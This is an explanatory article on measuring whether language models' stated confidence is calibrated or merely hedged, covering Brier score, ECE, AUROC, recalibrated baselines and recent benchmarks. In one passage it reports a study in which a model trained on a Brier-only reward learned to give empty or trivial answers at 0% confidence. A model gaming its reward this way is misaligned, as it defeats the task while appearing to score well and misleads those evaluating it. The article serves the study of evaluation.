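# Measuring whether language models' conclusions are calibrated or merely hedged

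## Calibration, hedging and structured reasoning methods

Large language models write true and false statements in the same fluent prose, so readers need some other sign of how likely an answer is to be right. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the claims it makes with 70 per cent confidence are true.

Developers and users have written many prompts, multi-step workflows and "skills" (packaged instructions that a model loads for a particular kind of task) to try to get calibrated conclusions. Many of these borrow methods from professional forecasters and analysts. Testing whether they work is hard because a model can appear calibrated by expressing the same doubt about everything it writes.

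### Calibration and discrimination

The standard illustration of calibration is weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated, as Dawid defined the term in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), if rain falls on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the same match holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one wet day after a 30 per cent forecast is almost no evidence of whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

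Dawid also saw that this standard is weak, since a forecaster could meet it by quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on forecasting theory, gives an example in which it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one. One forecaster announces a 100 per cent chance of rain before each odd day and 0 per cent before each even day, while another announces 50 per cent every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of all days, but only the first forecaster's predictions help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

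The colleague lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, whatever the average level of the numbers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe an equivalent language model, which attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. It has perfect calibration but no discrimination. It is calibrated only because 0.6 equals the base rate, the share of claims in the test that are true. If it got 30 per cent right on harder questions, the same constant would overstate its reliability by 30 percentage points. Similarly, the forecaster in *Safe Probability* (2016) who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is roughly calibrated in the Netherlands, but would be badly calibrated in Cairo.

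Forecasts can also be badly calibrated and still separate likely events from unlikely ones. The Weather Channel has admitted to exaggerating small chances of rain, so that a 5 per cent chance might be reported as 20 per cent, while a 60 per cent chance was reported as 60. Its low figures still indicated drier days, and a viewer who knew the habit could correct for it. Dawid mentions the usual remedy, which is to read "30 per cent" as "20 per cent" if rain follows only 20 per cent of a forecaster's 30 per cent forecasts. An evaluator can do the same for a language model by fitting a simple rescaling on questions with known answers and applying it to new ones. A rescaling that preserves the order of the numbers can repair calibration but can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the ranking of the claims unchanged.

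### Hedges, blanket hedging and abstention

Most answers give no percentage and express any doubt through their wording. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "it may be that". The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that hedges make statements fuzzier or less fuzzy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) builds on his work. When Terranova and colleagues asked English-speaking annotators for the lowest and highest confidence that various expressions could convey, the two bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average.

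Suppose that someone asks a model who designed the Sydney Opera House, when it opened and how many tiles cover its roof. The model has the architect and the year right. It has the tiles wrong, since the true figure is a little over one million. Here is the same content with three treatments of doubt:

| Treatment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flat assertion | Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. It opened in 1973. Its roof has 1.5 million tiles. |
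| Doubt on every sentence | Jørn Utzon probably designed the Sydney Opera House. It probably opened in 1973. Its roof probably has 1.5 million tiles. |
| Doubt on the weak claim | Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. It opened in 1973. Its roof has perhaps 1.5 million tiles, but I am not sure of that number. |

The answer with "probably" in every sentence is an example of blanket hedging, which expresses about the same doubt about every claim, whether or not the claim is likely to be wrong. As a group, its sentences are not badly calibrated, since two of the three are true and "probably" is a fair word for a two-in-three chance. But a reader with time to check only one fact can't tell which to check, whereas the answer that hedges only the claim about the tiles shows the reader where the error is. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor, who doesn't need to know everything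 as long as patients can tell a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

Faithful uncertainty is the goal of wording each claim so that the doubt it expresses matches the model's internal uncertainty about it. A claim can meet this goal and still be false. If the model would answer "1.5 million" every time anyone asked, stating that figure without a hedge would be faithful even though the figure is wrong.

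A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" instead of the tile count. The share of questions it does answer is its coverage. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) show that coverage depends on the question. They asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Coverage fell from 98.3 to 66.3 per cent, because the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Asking was sensible, and it would have been a mistake to count it as a wrong answer.

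Abstaining from doubtful answers also discards correct ones, however, and how many depends on discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence and an error rate of 25 per cent. To reduce errors to 5 per cent by abstaining, the model had to discard 52 per cent of its correct answers, because right and wrong answers often had similar confidence scores.

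### Where to read a model's confidence

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model states in its own output, such as "73%". It needs only one extra line in the prompt and is easy to score. But the model generates the figure as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may carry very little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (three to nine billion parameters) stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Like blanket hedging, such uniform confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

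Ordinary users see the model's wording. To score it, an evaluator first has to convert phrases into numbers, usually with the help of human annotators, so the fuzziness described above also affects the scores.

An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the evaluator can ask the same question ten times and count how many answers match. If eight match, the confidence is 80 per cent. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that a confident model should give stable answers. Its weakness is that a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will repeat it in all ten answers.

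Token probabilities are the measure of confidence most directly tied to how a model generates text. A token is a word or piece of a word, and before writing each one the model computes a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Free text is harder to assess this way, because the same fact can be phrased in many ways and a low probability may reflect an unusual choice of words. Many commercial services also hide these probabilities. Other options include training a second model to predict when the first will err and reading confidence from a model's internal states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its survey of approaches.

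The four main ways of measuring a model's confidence give different results. Terranova and colleagues compared them on 23 versions of openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, then wording, then stated percentages. On open questions, which they tried with fewer models, wording did slightly better than token probabilities, though both were poor. When the prompt asked for a hedged answer and supplied examples, the average gap between confidence in the option letters and accuracy grew from 11 points to 28. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Still, results for a model's stated percentages don't show how well calibrated its wording is, and changing the prompt can disturb the signal an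 evaluator wants to measure.

### What structured reasoning methods ask for

A structured reasoning method is a set of steps that a model is told to follow before it reaches a conclusion. The natural comparison is a baseline prompt, which asks only for an answer and a confidence. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the text of 37 variations on such a prompt for questions about future events, some of them short.

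The simplest structured reasoning method is to tell the model to work step by step and explain its reasoning at each stage, without specifying what the steps should contain.

Base-rate prompts are more specific. One of the forecasting questions was whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The model should first ask how often similar events have happened (forecasters also call this frequency a base rate), start from that figure, and then adjust for the particulars of X. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting systems, calls this the outside view and justifies it as a guard against vivid but unrepresentative stories. Its instructions also tell the model to mark each piece of evidence as an established fact, a plausible inference or a guess, and to weight it accordingly.

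Bayesian updating makes the adjustment explicit. The model starts with a prior probability and revises it after each piece of evidence, according to how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the prior is 20 per cent, the odds are one to four. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true doubles the odds to two to four, a probability of one in three. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know that the evidence is twice as likely, and a model that makes up this ratio will still produce a tidy calculation.

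Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method from intelligence work, described in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles originally written for the CIA. The analyst makes a grid of rival explanations and evidence, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help choose between them. The grid can rank explanations, but it does not by itself give a probability. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, includes the method as a skill for language models, alongside skills for testing hidden assumptions and ordering events in time. It also includes a single-pass baseline.

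In a premortem, as described in Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a team assumes that its project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas an ordinary review asks what might go wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues adapted this by having the model imagine, before it gives a forecast, one case in which the event has happened and one in which it definitely has not.

The evidence for some of these techniques is weaker than their reputations suggest. Heuer's chapter on *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "proven process", while a reference note on *The premortem* describes the academic literature on that technique as thin. Even strong results with human analysts would not show that the techniques work for language models. Heuer's procedure is meant to address human cognitive limitations, and a model may go wrong in other ways.

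### Three claims in one promise

The statement that a method "yields calibrated conclusions" combines three claims, some of which can be true while others are false. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), evaluations have generally examined hedging, verbalised confidence or abstention in isolation, which makes it easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for all three.

Testing whether a model's conclusions are calibrated requires grouping many conclusions with known answers by the model's confidence, then comparing that confidence with the share in each group that proved true. A model that is always 60 per cent confident can pass this test if 60 per cent of its conclusions are true.

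Another test is whether a model expresses more doubt about its false claims than its true ones. A confidence measure can do well on this test without assessing the answers at all. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and evaluated a measure that reflected only the difficulty of the question. It was almost perfectly calibrated and rated a right answer above a wrong one in 83 per cent of random pairings, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. A model that hedges whenever a topic sounds obscure could also do well without being able to tell which of its statements are likely to be wrong.

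The remaining claim is that the method caused the result. Testing this requires running the same model on the same questions with and without the method. Schoenegger and colleagues included a prompt that warned the model against overconfidence. With the warning, its forecasts lay an average of 13.7 percentage points from the 50 per cent midpoint, compared with 13.4 points at baseline, and accuracy was practically identical. Without the baseline, a reader might have credited the warning for the forecasts' caution.

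A method can improve on the baseline's calibration by raising accuracy alone. For example, a model might state 90 per cent confidence in every answer and be right 70 per cent of the time. If a method raises its accuracy to 85 per cent, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, although the stated confidence hasn't changed and still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A fair comparison therefore also includes a recalibrated baseline, which applies a simple rescaling, fitted on separate questions with known answers, to the plain prompt's probabilities. If this baseline matches the method's calibration, the method's extra steps are justified only if they produce better answers or confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

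## What the scoring mathematics can tell apart

Suppose three responders each attach a confidence to the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true. A gives 95 per cent every time. B gives 60 per cent every time, which is the numerical equivalent of hedging every claim. C gives 90 per cent for 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 30 per cent for the other 50, of which 15 are true. Only C's numbers help a reader decide which claims to check. Evaluators mostly use three scores for data like these. One of them gives B and C the same result, and another gives A and B the same result.

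### The Brier score, ECE and AUROC

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A loses 0.05² = 0.0025 on each true claim and 0.95² = 0.9025 on each false one, for an average of 0.3625. B scores 0.24 and C scores 0.15.

The Brier score squares the gap so that a responder does best by stating the honest probability. If a claim has a chance p of being true and a responder says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The plain average gap lacks this property, and scoring by it would favour overstatement. B's average gap on the 100 claims is 0.48, but someone who said 100 per cent every time would get 0.40.

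Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, the evaluator finds the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. A's answers all fall in one bin with a gap of 0.35, so its ECE is 0.35. B and C both have an ECE of zero.

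Bins can also hide errors. If C's numbers were swapped, with 30 per cent on the mostly true claims and 90 per cent on the mostly false ones, ten bins would give an ECE of 0.6, but a single bin would give zero because average confidence and average accuracy would both be 60 per cent.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs in the example. C gives the true claim higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them and ties in 750, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. Every pair is a tie for A and B, so both get 0.5, the same as guessing.

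### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, which is its strength and also the reason that a single total can mislead. In 1973 Murphy published a way to split it into three parts. The evaluator groups the claims by stated probability and calculates:

- reliability, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims in the group that are true. Despite the name, lower is better.
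- resolution, the average squared gap between the share true in each group and the share true overall. Higher is better.
- uncertainty, the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. This depends on the claims and not on the confidences.

The averages weight each group by its size. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

| Responder | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | ECE | AUROC |
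|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 95% | 0.3625 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| B: always 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: 90% or 30% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.81 |

Suppose a new prompt turns a model from A into B. Its Brier score falls by a third and its ECE falls to zero. Both improvements are real, and the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but all of the gain is in reliability. The model's confidence separates true claims from false ones no better than before. If a developer reported only the Brier score, readers couldn't tell this prompt from one that improved that separation.

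The total can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose C keeps the same two groups of claims but assigns 99 per cent confidence to the first and 80 per cent to the second. Discrimination is unchanged, but the Brier score rises to about 0.28, which is worse than B's. An evaluator who looked only at the total would choose B, which hedges every claim equally, over C, which gives the weaker half of its claims lower confidence.

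*Calibeating* recommends testing experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. That is good advice for choosing between B and C, since both are calibrated and any difference in their Brier scores must come from sorting. But when calibration has also changed, the Brier score alone doesn't show where an improvement came from.

The uncertainty term distorts comparisons between models, or prompts, that differ in accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, reports that in Chinese the open model LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE, 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, about 0.20. The paper traces this to low confidence on answers that were mostly wrong. For example, a model that is always wrong and always gives 42 per cent confidence has an ECE of 0.42 but a Brier score of only 0.18, which is better than B's. The paper advises against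 interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance.

Resolution also doesn't measure whether higher confidence goes with true claims or false ones. The version of C with its numbers reversed still has a resolution of 0.09, because its two groups still differ in how often they are true. Its AUROC is 0.19, so an evaluator who reports both figures will catch the reversal.

### The recalibrated baseline

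Many prompts tell a model to be less confident. The simplest thing such an instruction could do is to pull every number towards the base rate by the same rule, for example:

new confidence = 0.6 + k × (old confidence − 0.6), with k between 0 and 1.

With k at one half, C's 90 and 30 per cent become 75 and 45. The claims stay in the same order, including ties. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays at 0.81. The ranking disappears only at k = 0, when every number becomes 60 per cent and C becomes the same as B.

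The pull can improve or worsen calibration, depending on the starting point. It raises C's ECE from 0 to 0.15. But with k at three quarters, it would turn a responder who said 100 and 20 per cent on the same two groups into C. An overconfident model can therefore look much better calibrated after an instruction that gives it no information about which of its answers are wrong.

The recalibrated baseline gets the same improvement from a fitted rule, without the instruction, so a method should have to beat that baseline as well as the plain prompt. A's recalibrated baseline is B, so a method that turns A into B only ties with it, at 0.24. A method that turns A into C beats it by 0.09, which is C's resolution.

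Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that this works in general. Reliability is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones, and resolution is the Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast minus that of the recalibrated ones. An evaluator can therefore calculate both by scoring three sets of forecasts, and can do the same with other scores.

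Recalibration has to be fitted on different questions from the ones being scored. If all 100 claims had different confidences, each would form its own group, and "recalibration" would replace each confidence with the outcome, 1 or 0. The recalibrated Brier score would then be a perfect zero even if the confidences were random. Real cases are less extreme, but the error is in the same direction. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that the split, when calculated on a sample, overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve. Using a simple rule with one or two fitted numbers reduces the problem.

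When the true answers arrive one at a time, recalibration doesn't need a separate set. A forecaster can replace each number with the frequency of the event on previous occasions when that number came up. *Calibeating* proves that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the whole reliability term, whatever the sequence of events.

Siegert warns that the other reference point, the overall base rate, is often too easy to beat. In forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, scored with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities, resolution was 0.079 against the long-run average climate. It fell to 0.043 against a forecast that carried over part of the previous year's temperature, because that forecast already captured the warming trend.

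The same can happen with questions put to a language model. Suppose C's 50 confident claims were all about geography and its 50 doubtful ones about medieval trade. A lookup table that assigned 90 per cent to geography and 30 per cent to trade would match C exactly. Measured against that table, C's resolution is zero, although its AUROC is still 0.81. So if a benchmark mixes easy and hard subjects, evaluators should report a comparison within each subject alongside the recalibrated baseline.

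### What a shift in confidence is worth

Moving from A to B still has value. People act on confidence, so better confidence numbers can lead to better actions even when they don't separate correct conclusions from incorrect ones.

If checking a claim costs £1 and relying on a false one costs £5, it pays to check any claim with less than an 80 per cent chance of being true. A reader who believes A checks nothing and relies on 40 false claims, at a cost of £200. A reader who believes B checks all 100 claims, at a cost of £100. A reader who believes C relies on the 50 confident claims, five of which are false, and checks the other 50, at a cost of £25 + £50 = £75. With these costs, moving from A to B saves £100, four times the £25 saved by moving from B to C.

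In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) define regret as the amount a decision-maker could have saved by responding differently to a forecast. A's reader has a regret of £100, since treating "95 per cent" as a signal to check would have halved the bill. The readers of B and C have none. Foster and Hart prove the general result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if every decision-maker who acts on them has no regret in the long run, as long as the stakes are bounded.

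However, having no regret does not mean having the lowest cost, as the £25 difference between B and C shows. The benefit of the shift also depends on the stakes. If checking costs £3, it is worthwhile only below 40 per cent, so readers of A and B rely on everything and each lose £200, while C's reader loses £175.

A prompt that moves a model from A to B may therefore be useful to someone who can't recalibrate because they have no questions with known answers. The evaluator should describe this benefit as a shift in the general level of confidence. The benefit will last only while the share of true claims stays near 60 per cent.

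Foster and Hart also show that comparisons of sorting depend more on the choice of scoring rule than comparisons of calibration do. A forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score is calibrated by every bounded proper scoring rule. But they construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, another proper rule. When two methods differ only slightly in resolution, a second score is worth trying before concluding that one is better.

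### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

B needs to know only the base rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed, non-random rule, Nature can always defeat it, for instance by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and sun whenever it is not. If the forecaster may randomise, it can bring its forecasts as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

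One simple procedure of this kind uses a fixed list of forecasts, say 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. The only weather data it needs is a tally of how often it has rained after each forecast. If it has rained exactly as often as one of the forecasts said it would, the forecaster announces that number again. Otherwise, because it can't rain less than 0 or more than 100 per cent of the time, the list must contain two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the upper one. The forecaster chooses between them by tossing a weighted coin. Rain helps correct the upper number's tally and a dry day helps correct the lower number's, and the weights keep the errors from building up on average.

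Some theorists responded by designing stricter tests that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Others found that randomised forecasts can pass a much wider range of tests than calibration alone. *Calibeating* treats the result as the reason to score sorting as well. A forecaster who notices that rain nearly always lasts exactly two days can pick out days on which the outcome is 90 per cent certain, which improves their Brier score. The tallying procedure doesn't guarantee this improvement. Calibration is still useful despite the theorem, because a reader who acts on the ignorant forecaster's numbers will have no regret.

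The procedure requires each outcome before the next forecast, so a language model answering a fixed set of questions without feedback is not using it. In that setting the easy way to pass is B's, and a model can do it by accident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a model that stated 85 to 100 per cent confidence on practically everything. It was badly overconfident on most question sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it happened to get about 90 per cent right, so its calibration looked excellent. Damani and colleagues call the match a spurious correlation.

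### How small samples inflate ECE

ECE can be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because it averages the absolute sizes of gaps between confidence and accuracy, and chance alone produces gaps. Suppose such a model gives 100 answers, all with confidence close to 70 per cent, and the evaluator ranks them by confidence and splits them into ten bins of ten. The bins should average seven right answers, but many will contain six or eight, and some five or nine. The average distance from seven is 1.12 answers, so the ECE comes out at about 0.11 when the true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 answers in ten bins it would be about 0.04, and getting it down to 0.01 would take around 13,000 answers.

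This bias favours blanket hedging. B puts all 100 answers in one bin, where chance produces an average gap of about 0.04. A perfectly calibrated model that used the whole scale evenly, with ten answers in each of ten bins, would show a gap of about 0.10. On a test of that size, B would usually look better calibrated, even though its hedging doesn't help readers tell which answers are right.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation, where the true error is known. They gave a simulated model the confidence pattern of a real image classifier, made it perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE with 15 bins on a million samples of 200 predictions each. The ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it makes well and badly calibrated models look more alike. It also affected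 the choice of recalibration method. When they chose among three methods for each of ten image classifiers, using the usual ECE led them to the best method three times, and using their own version did so seven times.

That version starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend a debiased ECE, which estimates the part of the gap due to chance and subtracts it. The debiased score did better for calibrated models, while the version that adds bins did better for miscalibrated ones. Bins with equal numbers of answers worked better than bins of equal width throughout. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the size of the overestimate can differ from model to model, so an evaluator can't assume that it cancels out in a comparison.

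Subtracting the bias can push a score slightly below zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) still prefers the debiased score for formal tests of whether a model is calibrated, because tests using the uncorrected score reject well-calibrated models too often.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more errors cancel within each bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias in a squared-gap version of ECE fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of answers, so eight times as many answers would justify twice as many bins.

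Bins are harder to choose for language models because their stated confidences cluster at a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's confidences on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100. Moving from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13 per cent of its value, since a bin edge near 95 can shift a large block of answers at once. *Beyond the Final Layer* found much less sensitivity for languages other than English, where errors were large. LLaMA-3's ECE stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 with 10 to 25 bins. Binning matters most when an evaluator compares two small errors, which is usually the case after a method has been reported to work.

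Sample size is the more serious problem. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias, drew random subsets of five sizes, 100 of each size, from a 771-item test and computed an eight-billion-parameter model's ECE on each subset. The ECE varied substantially more across subsets of 50 items than across subsets of 500.

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, uses no bins, so a tiny change in an answer's confidence can't move it from one bin to another. At each level of confidence, it compares confidence with outcomes across all the nearby answers, giving closer ones more weight. But smooth ECE still measures only calibration, and B's would be close to zero. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smooth ECE plots revealed the faults of one recalibration method but made it much harder to choose between two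 others, because the plots don't show how informative the remaining confidences are. The paper's own diagrams show both calibration and how informative the confidences are.

### When a model rates its own answers

A language model that states a confidence in its own answer can get a perfect Brier score with a wrong answer, because it chooses both the answer and the confidence. A weather forecaster can't do this, because forecasters don't choose the weather. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "a teapot" with 0 per cent confidence, its Brier score is zero, the best possible.

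Damani and colleagues saw a model exploit this loophole in training. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to get more of a numerical reward, and based the reward only on the Brier score. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0 per cent confidence. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00, but so was its accuracy. AUROC could not be calculated because there were no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

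Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for being right:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

A right answer at 60 per cent confidence receives a reward of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, a wrong one at the same confidence receives −0.36, and the teapot receives 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's real chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers whose stated confidence is accurate in this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

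The first part follows from the Brier score being proper. For the second, suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly reports p. The expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.36, which is higher than the teapot answer's. With the Brier term alone, its expected reward would be −0.24, which is lower than the teapot answer's.

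Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalties, and under it an honest answer earns less on average than a deliberately wrong one unless the honest answer has at least about a 65 per cent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested both scores on a toy task in which the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown five-way lottery but could also name an invalid option. With the logarithmic reward, it nearly always named the invalid option at 0 per cent confidence, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier reward, it chose valid options and was right 34 per cent of the time. The logarithmic version did not collapse on ordinary questions, so the loophole doesn't always cause problems in practice.

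For the main experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so that many questions called for real doubt. These are the results on HotpotQA itself and averaged over six question sets that the model had not trained on:

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
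|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, the university's announcement of the work, leads with a fall in calibration error of up to 90 per cent with no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, recalibration could have produced that fall. The ordinary model behaved like A, since its Brier score is what it would get by claiming certainty every time. Replacing its confidence with a constant 63 per cent would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.23. RLCR reached 0.21, so the constant would have provided roughly 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement in the Brier score.

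The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but the ordinary model's token probabilities scored slightly higher, at 0.72. Those probabilities were badly calibrated, but rescaling them could have fixed that without changing the ranking.

The case for RLCR is stronger on the six unfamiliar sets. Its AUROC held up at 0.68, while the token probabilities' AUROC dropped to 0.60. A constant confidence score would also have transferred poorly, because accuracy varied widely from one set to another. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still large, though, and the gains varied across models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

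MIT EECS describes the theorem as a guarantee of accurate and well-calibrated models. Strictly, it establishes which answers and confidences would earn the most reward, and training may not find them. For evaluation the lesson is simpler. Whenever a model picks the answers that it then rates, accuracy has to appear next to every calibration score. (Tests that let models decline to answer face a related problem, and some deal with it by deducting marks for wrong answers.)

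### What a given AUROC costs in lost answers

It is hard to tell from an AUROC of 0.7 what a user would gain. In an abstention simulation, Yona and colleagues drew confidence scores for 25,000 artificial answers from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and recalibrated the scores until the smooth ECE was only 0.014. The AUROC was 0.71, and cutting errors from 25 to 5 per cent by abstaining meant losing 52 per cent of the right answers.

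The 5 per cent is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. At that point the model answers about 41 per cent of the questions, and about one in eight of its answers is still wrong. Reducing errors to 5 per cent of the answers given would mean giving up about 97 per cent of the correct answers, on the same two distributions.

Better discrimination reduces the share of right answers lost in meeting the original target, to about 28 per cent at an AUROC of 0.85 and below 5 per cent at 0.95. Yona and colleagues put published results for factual questions mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Several of those results come from GPT-4 and other older models, so the range may not describe current systems, but the relation between overlap and lost right answers doesn't depend on the model's age.

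AUROC alone does not determine how many right answers a model must give up to reduce its errors. C's AUROC is 0.81, below the 0.85 in the simulation. If C declines the 50 claims that it rates at 30 per cent, its errors fall from 40 to 5 per cent of all claims, and it gives up 15 of its 60 right answers, or 25 per cent. C cuts errors by more than the simulation does, and gives up a smaller share of its right answers, because its mistakes are concentrated in one group. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers kept against errors remaining, and checking whether a method keeps more right answers than the baseline at the same error rate. B has no such curve because it gives every claim the same number, so it can only answer everything or nothing.

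## Benchmarks that ask models for a probability

A useful baseline for any probability test is to assign every claim the base rate of true claims. When half the claims are true, this baseline has a Brier score of 0.25. In several recent benchmarks, models score worse than the baseline even when their confidence carries some information about which claims are true.

### Judging biological hypotheses

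In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from published results on the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a measurement that the model doesn't see.

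One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included one result where the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and another where the drug raised it by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. The hypothesis was true, but the evidence left considerable doubt.

Igoe and colleagues assembled 96,000 hypotheses for training and tested models on 6,000 others, half of them true. They queried the commercial models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. They also tested the open model Qwen3-30B and several versions of it, called Ibis0, that they had trained on the task. The calibration error in this table is related to smooth ECE, and the last column gives the Brier score after a simple rescaling fitted on separate questions.

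| Forecaster | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
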